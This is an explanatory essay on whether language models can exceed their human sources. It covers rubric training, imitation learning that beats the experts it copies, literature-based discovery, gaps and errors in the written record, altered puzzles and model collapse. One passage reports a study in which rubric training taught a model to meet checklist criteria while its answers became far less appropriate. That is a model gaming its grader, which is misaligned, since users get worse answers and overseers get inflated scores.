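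Other researchers have automated more of the process. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains one model to write the rubrics for another, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes earlier work in which the model being trained grades its own answers. These models learned what a good answer looks like from human text and human graders, so they still depend on human expertise, but a new field may require fewer hours of experts' time.

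Developers evidently still think human judgement is worth paying for. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to criticise the AI's answers. A spokeswoman said some contractors had used AI this way, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

### Whether training in one field improves others

Some evidence suggests that rubric training on one set of tasks also improves models on related ones. If the gains extended to other fields, developers would not need to buy expertise from every profession separately. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM 4.6 in a simulated workplace with expert-written rubrics. The share of new tasks it completed there rose from 25 to 37 per cent, and its scores on three outside tests rose by between 4.5 and 7.4 points. All three tests also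 involve using software tools, so they were fairly similar to what the model had practised. The researchers work for Surge AI, which builds these environments.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested models on a subject further from their training. It trained three models on general conversations, using rubrics that a model had improved, and all three then did better on 1,000 difficult health conversations scored with physicians' criteria. This is a problem for Patel's argument, because that round of training used no medical rubrics.

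The improvement may partly come from learning to satisfy checklists. An answer that mentions more things will usually meet more criteria, whatever the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found signs of this in a model with 4 billion weights. Ordinary rubric training raised the model's average on seven tests outside the target field by 6.4 points, but lowered its score by 2.6 points on MedQA, a medical exam that uses no rubric. In the target field, its score for meeting the requirements rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The untrained model's answers had been appropriate largely because they were cautious and left out most of the requirements. A revised form of rubric training brought appropriateness back up to 36.8.

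In the same study, training models to imitate example answers transferred less well than rubric training. It lowered the score of a model with 8 billion weights by 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. This advantage for rubrics seems real, but a more convincing experiment would train a model on law, for example, and then test it on medicine without a checklist.

### Problems without experts

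Everything developers buy this way is knowledge that someone already has and can put into words. Chiao told Gold that experience gives a physician a gut feeling that goes beyond a patient's history and laboratory results and is hard to write into a rubric. Experts may also disagree about what belongs in one. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write rubrics for jokes, and Foody found that people's ideas of what is funny differed too much for a single standard.

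Experts can also misjudge how difficult a problem will be for a model. According to Dagens PS, Grechuk writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve within two years, enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets the answer half an hour later.

A developer can still hire the people who know the most about an open problem. These experts can supply known methods, partial results and similar problems that have been solved, and they can describe what a valid proof must contain. But they can't write a reference answer, which the best rubrics in the medical experiment relied on. They also can't reliably give partial credit, because nobody knows which of two unfinished approaches leads to a solution. A proof checker removes the need for their judgement, but it gives a reward only when an attempt succeeds, so the model has nothing to learn from until then.

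## How a model can outperform the people it learned from

Step 3 of the dependence argument, that a learner cannot do better than its source, looks strongest when a model learns only by imitation. Pretraining has no verifier or rubric, and it doesn't reward a model for being right where an author was wrong, so one might expect the model to be no better than the best of the people it imitates.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on the chess games of weak players, and two of the models played better than any of those players. The researchers say a model transcends the people it was trained to imitate if its average score on a set of test questions is higher than the best average any of them gets on the same set.

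### Averaging out errors

Suppose five advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so one adviser's mistake tells you nothing about whether the others are mistaken too. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five advisers are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. The majority vote is right 83.7 per cent of the time, although each adviser alone is right only 70 per cent of the time. With 101 such advisers, the vote would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

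A model trained on the advisers' answers doesn't get this benefit automatically. It learns how often each answer occurs, and a program then draws an answer at random using those probabilities. If 70 per cent of the advice is right, the model is right 70 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any group of experts who are each equally likely to have supplied each training example, a perfect imitator's score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's.

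The temperature setting changes this by controlling how random the draw is. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. Close to zero, the program nearly always picks the most likely answer, which amounts to taking a vote among the people who wrote the training text.

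Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat every expert it learned from at a low enough temperature if, and only if, it would beat them by always picking the most likely answer. This can happen even with a single expert. If a chess player usually finds the best move but sometimes plays a random one, the best move is still the most likely, and a model that always picks it will play better than the player did. It can also happen when several experts each know a different part of a subject and guess at random elsewhere, because their guesses are spread over many answers and the right answer is still the most common.

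### The chess experiment

The researchers used human games from Lichess, a free chess server, written out as lists of moves. Each of their models had 50 million weights and was trained only to predict the next character. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three strengths.

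At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. This is a large gain for the model capped at 1000, because under the usual rating formula a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score a little over 90 per cent against them. The ratings come from games against a program and might be somewhat different against people. At a temperature of 1, neither model rose above its cap, as the theory predicts.

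Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes, so a model that plays the most common move avoids most of them.

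The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player is not a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. In common positions, players' moves varied less as the cap rose. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. The researchers also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

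### Errors that everyone shares

The five advisers' errors were independent, but real people's errors often are not. Suppose all five learned from the same textbook, which gives the wrong answer to one question in five. To still be right 70 per cent of the time overall, each adviser must get 87.5 per cent of the other questions right. A majority vote will then get 98.4 per cent of those questions right but repeat all the textbook's errors, so it will be right 78.7 per cent of the time overall. Adding more advisers who used the same textbook cannot raise this above 80 per cent.

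Lowering the temperature can also make a model less accurate. If nine in ten authors repeat a misconception, a model that gives answers in the same proportion will be right one time in ten, but at a temperature of zero it will always repeat the misconception.

A model can still do well on such questions if the people who know the answer write about them more than other people do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection, one of three routes to transcendence. The other two are skill denoising, which averages out errors, and skill generalization, which combines knowledge that no single expert had.

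If a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, each will score 60 per cent on a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions. A model that copied them in proportion to how much each wrote on a subject would also score 60 per cent if they wrote equally often about both. But if the lawyer wrote 90 per cent of the legal text and the doctor 90 per cent of the medical text, the model would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84 per cent, of the questions in each field, and would beat both of them on the whole test without any change of temperature.

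To test the three routes, Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world. They took a network of facts about people, places and occupations, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained models on the paragraphs.

In the test of averaging, each of 100 experts knew a fifth of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. At a low temperature, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. This worked because about 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the others gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy was close to that of a single expert.

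In the test of selection, each expert knew just 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. The model still reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects. People on the web often write outside their expertise, as when people who are not doctors write about diets, so selection probably works better there for some subjects than for others.

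### Combining what no one person knew

Averaging and selection both require that somebody already knows the answer, and in the third test nobody did. One expert might know who wrote a novel, while another knows where that writer was born. Neither can say where the novel's author was born, but the two facts together give the answer.

Abreu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion weights on paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both halves. They tested it on questions whose halves were known to different experts. It answered 34 per cent correctly, while guessing from which names tend to go together scored 20 per cent. The model knew nearly all the single facts, so in most of its failures it knew both halves but did not combine them. Varying how the single facts were phrased raised the score only to 37 per cent.

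Letting the model write out the middle step, here the novelist's name, raised its accuracy to over 60 per cent. Writing the name down splits the question into two ordinary lookups. This partly answers Patel's puzzle about why models that have learned so many facts make so few connections between them. A model that answers at once may fail to connect two facts it can recall separately, and early chatbots mostly answered at once.

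The result also contradicts a stronger form of step 3 than the chess experiment did. The chess models played moves that weak players also knew how to play, only more consistently, whereas this model answered questions that none of its sources could have answered alone. The two experts could have worked out the answers by talking to each other.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

In real science, that conversation often never happens. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn, because the findings they depend on are in fields whose researchers do not read each other's work.

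His first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes spasm and cut off the blood supply. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. The two groups of articles did not cite each other. *EpiphaNet*, a later paper on software for this kind of search, describes how Swanson began with the Raynaud's articles, a few of which reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells less flexible than normal. He then searched articles that did not mention Raynaud's for anything that changed the blood in the opposite direction, and found fish oil.

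Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31 to 46 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another illness, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit.

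In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took an early report of the trial as support for his method. But the trial was small, and *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a much later review of the disease, still cites it to suggest only that fish oil may make symptoms less severe. It is also unclear whether the Albany researchers got the idea from Swanson. They gave their own reason for expecting a benefit, which was that the fatty acids in fish oil help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood.

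Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) say in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that nobody can know whether a connection has already occurred to someone, so they claim only that nobody had published it. In one of their seven examples, eleven separate chains of published findings linked migraine to a lack of magnesium. More than a dozen research groups later reported either that migraine patients were short of magnesium or that supplements helped them.

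Swanson's cases are exceptions to step 2 of the dependence argument, because the record already contained both halves of a plausible answer. An even simpler exception is a problem that everyone believes is open but that was solved in a forgotten paper. This has happened with several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Choosing the right pair of findings is much harder than joining them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* repeated Swanson's searches with software that ranked every indirect connection by how many intermediate terms the two subjects shared. Fish oil came 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's, so a researcher working down from the top would have had to rule out about a thousand other candidates first. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine.

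Swanson and Smalheiser left this choice to people because they thought recognising a meaningful connection took a high level of expertise. Their software only compared the words in article titles. A language model can read the articles and may be able to make a reasonable first selection, but a model that can connect two facts may still not choose well enough to save researchers' time.

### Facts that no document states

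Both halves of Swanson's argument were in print, but a fact can also be implied by thousands of documents together when none of them states any part of it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) reports the experiment that Demski cited, in which a model learned the distances from an unnamed city to known ones and could then name the city.

The researchers hid five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) behind labels such as "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements about each one's distance or direction from known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so the model couldn't simply copy the answers for a nearby city. The researchers also added small random errors to the distances so that these wouldn't match any the model had memorised.

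When asked what a label stood for, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time. When asked to pick a food eaten there from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent. The training statements contained no questions of either kind. Presumably, the model could already estimate roughly how far Paris is from everywhere else, so treating the label as another name for Paris was the easiest way to predict the distances.

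A second task used coin flips. A single flip gives almost no evidence of whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers calculated that telling the two apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models they trained on such flips did not often state the right figure, but the probabilities the models gave to the two answers were enough to identify the coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

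The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 could often write down a simple rule, such as adding 14, after seeing only its inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complicated rules. GPT-4 did better on every task the researchers used to compare the two models. The researchers built each training set to contain one kind of evidence and little else, whereas ordinary text is full of irrelevant material. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in the more complex cases that would matter in practice.

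### Predicting the results of experiments

Published neuroscience research is more like the coin flips than like Swanson's two literatures. Thousands of studies bear on a typical question, and many of them are noisy or would not replicate. If models can find a pattern in these studies, they should be able to predict results before they are published.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by replacing "increases" with "decreases". Experts had to say which version was real. For the models, the researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average training penalty per token,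 and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

Fifteen models answered an average of 81.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 experts and 50 per cent for guessing. Experts who rated their knowledge of the topic most highly were right 66.2 per cent of the time. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones.

Several checks count against the possibility that the models had seen the abstracts in training. They did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier papers were more likely to have circulated as drafts. A small model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch, on papers that did not include the test items, also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they must also have been using the background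 and methods.

It's less clear that this amounts to predicting an experiment's result. Scientists write the opening of an abstract after they know the result, and may frame the question in a way that hints at the answer. The experts saw the same hints, but a model may be better at picking them up. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at the test, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. The models may therefore do well without reasoning about the brain as a neuroscientist would.

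Averaging alone might account for much of the gap. If experts who are each right 63.4 per cent of the time made independent errors, a majority vote of five would be right about 74 per cent of the time and a vote of eleven about 82 per cent, slightly more than the models. A fairer test would therefore compare a model with a group. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Can large language models help predict results*, using a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4 did only slightly better than the group. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts.

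Models have a smaller advantage on harder tests. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences, models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time and human experts about 20 per cent. The experts were much better than the models at judging which predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. A laboratory deciding which experiments to skip would need that judgement as much as accuracy.

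### What remains of step 3

Step 3 is false if "source" means any one person who contributed to the training text. It is also false if "source" means the answers that people have written down, since models have named cities that no training document named and combined sets of facts that no single expert knew. So imitation alone does not limit a model to repeating what somebody already knew.

In each of these cases, though, people had already written down the pieces of the answer. A vote works only if more people choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, and selection works only if somebody who knows the answer writes about it. Swanson's method requires both halves to be in print. If every author shares an error, or if the answer depends on a measurement nobody has made, a model can't get the right answer by imitation.

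How much this rules out depends on what counts as a piece. In mathematics, the written record includes the axioms and the rules of inference, so in one sense it contains the pieces of every theorem that follows from them. The difficulty with an open conjecture is then finding the right combination among an enormous number of useless ones, as with fish oil at number 1,025 but on a far larger scale.

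Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, which presumably means acquiring an ability that none of the experts had, even in part. A model can't do this by imitation through any of their three routes. Programs that mastered board games without seeing any human games developed their own strategies, but they learned from winning and losing.

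## Where human records are wrong, thin or missing

Some faults in the human record are much easier to fix than others. A developer can add a missing document to the training data, but only if somebody has written it.

### Mistakes that many authors make

A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and by convention a result is significant if the value is below 0.05. Values of 0.049 and 0.051 provide almost the same evidence, but many researchers report the first as an effect and the second as no effect. A model that imitates their writing would tend to make the same mistake, and *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do so at the common thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10.

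Models can also repeat a popular belief when research has shown otherwise. In one famous study, nurseries began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on findings like this one, and they were right about the nursery fines only 39 per cent of the time. Models were not detectably more accurate on heavily cited studies than on others, whereas their accuracy on trivia rises with the number of documents that contain the answer. The researchers concluded that the models had learned the findings but failed to use those that contradicted intuition.

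Journals correct some errors by retracting papers, but the original text usually stays online and other papers keep citing it. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) asked a panel of chatbots in April 2025 whether vaccines cause autism. All of them said no, and most mentioned the retracted 1998 study that started the idea. So many people have written about that study's faults that the written record also includes the correction.

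Language models don't always mention that a paper has been retracted. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) had the small model GPT-4o mini assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. It assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retraction or the criticism. A larger model with a search tool might do better, because it could look up a paper's current status.

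Most unreliable findings are never retracted. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published its repeats of 100 psychology experiments. Of the repeats, 36 per cent had a significant result, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. A model trained on the original papers would have learned both the claims that failed and the claims that held up, in the same confident wording.

### Subjects with little text

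Researchers can measure the effect of thin human records by giving models the same programming problems in a common language and a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) used five languages that hobbyists invented as curiosities, such as Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Models that solved 85 to 95 per cent of problems on ordinary programming tests solved 0 to 11 per cent of equivalent problems in these languages. Some of the gap must come from the languages themselves, which are awkward by design and hard for people too.

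Giving a model reference material to read can make up for thin training data. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, when given a grammar, a word list and some example sentences, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The model still needed a grammar that a linguist had gone to New Guinea to write.

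In specialist fields, a model may know the usual method but not the exceptions. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tested this with 72 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science. For a small rise in carbon dioxide from a concentration C₀ to C, the extra heat trapped is close to

S(C − C₀)

where S is a constant. For a large rise, the formula is

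S·C₀·ln(C/C₀)

S·C₀ is 5.35 watts per square metre. If the concentration rises by 1 per cent, the two formulas give nearly the same answer, 0.0535 and 0.0532. If it doubles, the first gives 5.35 and the second gives the correct answer, 3.71.

Ran and colleagues wrote matched problems that differed only in whether the standard formula was valid. Sixteen configurations of open models scored 13 to 57 percentage points lower when it wasn't. Between 32 and 69 per cent of their wrong answers were within 2 per cent of the value the standard formula gives, so the models had often calculated correctly with a formula that didn't apply.

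Telling the models that the standard formula did not hold raised their scores by at most 8.4 points, while giving them the right formula closed most of the gap. On 17 of the mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 23 per cent unaided, 54 per cent with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97 per cent with the right formula alone. It could therefore do the physics once someone supplied the formula. The models may have missed the right formulas because textbooks presumably print the standard ones far more often than the exceptions.

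### What never reaches the record

Human records omit results that researchers never published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the American drug regulator's judgements of 74 registered trials with what appeared in journals. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive (51 per cent). Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of these appeared positive (94 per cent), partly because 11 unfavourable trials were presented as successes. A model trained only on the journals would learn that nearly every trial succeeded, and it could not learn the results of the 23 unpublished trials from them.

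This kind of publication bias matters for open problems because a model may propose an experiment that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned without publishing the results.

Other knowledge is missing because people can't easily put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied it in physics laboratories for decades, describes the case of the TEA laser, a high-voltage device that many scientists tried to build from circuit diagrams. They put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied that group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which the laser needed to work.

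A builder could follow this practice without knowing why it worked. Physicists later explained it in terms of the lead's inductance, and the explanation then entered the written record. Collins and Thorne conclude that people can usually put such knowledge into words eventually, but that scientists in an active field keep producing more of it. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI similarly wrote that repeating other people's experiments often means flying in someone from the original laboratory to show how they got the machine to work.

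*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that offers some evidence on how well written help conveys hands-on skill. The trial gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could use language models as well. About four people in the group with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the other group (6.6 per cent).

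Too few people finished to rule out a useful benefit from the models. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In a pooled estimate, they were 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups had plenty of written instructions, and over 90 per cent of each failed to finish, as Collins would expect. Lack of time or motivation could also explain the failures, and models from 2026 may give better help.

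### Things too obvious to write

People also leave out what everyone knows. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Presumably very few documents state this, while many recommend walking short distances.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model could answer "drive" without having considered the car at all, simply because it favours the cautious option. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which removes the difficulty of carrying it. They scored each model by

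S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often the model chooses the cautious action when the hidden difficulty applies, and p(R) is how often it does so when the edit has removed it. A model that always says "drive" scores zero.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the difficulty applied, but chose the cautious action 18 per cent of the time when the difficulty didn't apply, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and human raters 0.87. Of the ten models, in versions available in July 2026, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters, at 0.88. The human score is inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters agreed.

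Models did worst on questions like the original car-wash question, where an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model said to drive 46 per cent of the time. Better prompts helped little, and only one of twelve planned comparisons showed a reliable gain. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) did find a structured prompt that led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100. Placing the same prompt inside longer instructions, like those in commercial products, cut the success rate to between 0 and 30 per cent.

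### Collins and Thorne on where the intelligence is

Collins and Thorne argue that gaps in the written record limit models more deeply than test scores suggest. They say new scientific ideas first develop in conversation within small groups of experts, who abandon most of them. The rest gradually reach print, and only then can a model learn them.

Their main example comes from a study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard type of detector. A university professor had written it, and one physicist called it "professionally done", but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it. They had not heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited each other, and the paper resembled many earlier attacks on relativity that physicists no longer took seriously. Collins adds that the physicists' training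 had taught them where to direct their attention.

A model with a search tool could look up several of these things. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone, but they object that rejecting ideas because they are rare would rule out every radical innovation along with the work of cranks. One of the physicists mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Their objection is a good one against judging papers by statistics, but it has less force against a model that can check a paper's argument, as a physicist could if he thought it worth the time.

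Collins and Thorne's second line of evidence comes from the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three. In 2023 the statistician Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching. A year or so later, chatbots answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think that people had discussed Fraser's version online by then, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

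To test this explanation, they set the game after an apocalypse, a version that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025, all 20 models on their panel gave switching as the answer, and those that mentioned the apocalypse described it as irrelevant. Ten people answered the same question, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one.

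A model can also give the familiar answer to a puzzle after the puzzle has been changed. Collins and Thorne cite a version of Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment in which a cat in a closed box may be alive or dead. When told that the cat was dead before it went into the box, GPT-4o still gave a 50 per cent chance that it was alive. Asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that holds them both, GPT-4o described several trips, as in the old puzzle that also includes a wolf and a cabbage. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing. They conclude that models seem to get cleverer because people write more down, and that the intelligence "is in the humans, not the LLMs".

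### Whether current models still fail

The apocalypse test is weaker evidence than the 20-to-0 contrast suggests. Collins and Thorne first explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the human respondents, which may have prompted them to look for what was different. They received 14 replies and discarded four, including one that was just "yes" and another that only refused to switch. The question also leaves out what the contestant wants. The models answered as if the contestant wanted a car and got the odds right, while two of the ten people wrongly thought that the remaining boxes had equal odds.

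Collins also tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle", but their theory needs to account for it, since it is hard to believe that anyone had discussed this version online. They also predict that models will solve the apocalypse problem once their article is well known. That would fit their theory, but it would fit equally well with newer models reasoning better, so only new puzzles can distinguish between the two explanations.

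Models were still failing many of these in 2025. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 new ones with different answers. Leading models solved nearly all the originals, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, solved only 60 per cent of the altered versions. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 30 per cent. In medicine, *MedEinst* (2026) changed the evidence in a case so that the obvious diagnosis no longer fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the obvious diagnosis 60.9 per cent of the time, more often than some less capable models.

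*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) has a better Monty Hall variant than the apocalypse one, because it states the contestant's aim. There are two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants the golden sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door the contestant did not choose and reveals the ordinary sheep.

The host has revealed the ordinary sheep, so the contestant must have first chosen either the golden sheep or the car. If she chose the golden sheep, he was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If she chose the car, he was equally likely to reveal either sheep. She is therefore twice as likely to have chosen the golden sheep as the car, and she should stay. Several models answered that she should switch, which is the answer to the original Monty Hall problem.

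Avena and colleagues found an average accuracy of 59 per cent on 20 counterintuitive problems, compared with 96 per cent on 50 standard exercises. The best system, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84 per cent on the counterintuitive problems.

Results from the newest models are mixed. Ran and colleagues tested frontier models on 46 problems from a separate set where the textbook method fails. Every model they tested scored 97 to 99 per cent when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and GPT-5.4 71 per cent. SimpleBench, a collection of everyday trick questions, lists Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent, just below the 83.7 per cent average of nine people. But in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected none of 20 flawed engineering problems about beams, and only five after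 the researchers made the assumptions explicit.

These results contradict Collins and Thorne's claim that models fail whenever the written record doesn't discuss a question. The clearest counterexample comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard set-up and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Collins and Thorne could reply that they always expected machines to do well where rules are fixed and social context is irrelevant, which describes most games and much of mathematics.

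Their argument is more convincing about the gravitational-wave paper than about the puzzles. A model can't work out what the physicists said to each other over lunch, however long it reasons, but with more reasoning it can notice that the cat in the puzzle is already dead, because that information is in the question.

### When models write the record

Models now produce much of the text that later models may learn from, which could make the record worse. Suppose one document in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and a developer trains a new model on 1,000 documents written by an old model that has learned exactly how common each subject is. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the new model learns nothing about the disease and has no information about it to pass on. The thin parts of the record disappear first, because there is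 practically no chance that the 1,000 documents would all omit a subject that takes up a tenth of the record.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this loss, known as model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10 per cent of the original text in each round.

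Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth has ten times the error of the first. If the new data is added to the old, the error after n generations is the first generation's error multiplied by

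1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the original data stayed in the mix. This answers the most alarming version of the worry, but keeping old text only preserves what people had already written.

Text written by models can also spread errors, and models seem unusually likely to be misled by each other's mistakes. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer and another model's mistaken reasoning to a problem, average accuracy fell by 34 per cent relative to the original score. It fell by only 7 per cent when they added a wrong answer with a justification they had made up.

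Asking several models for a second opinion helps less than one might hope, because their answers are often alike. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28 per cent of the difficult puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), but 73 per cent of those that GPT-6.1 failed. Some puzzles are harder for everyone, so this doesn't prove that the models share weaknesses, but a researcher who gives GPT-6.1's failures to Opus 5.5 will usually get another failure.

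People may also stop adding to the record. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have modelled how this could happen, and MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises their argument. Someone deciding how to invest needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from bonds, and specific knowledge of her own finances. People normally learn both together, and some of what they learn reaches others. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution on a public forum, although most of the benefit goes to strangers.

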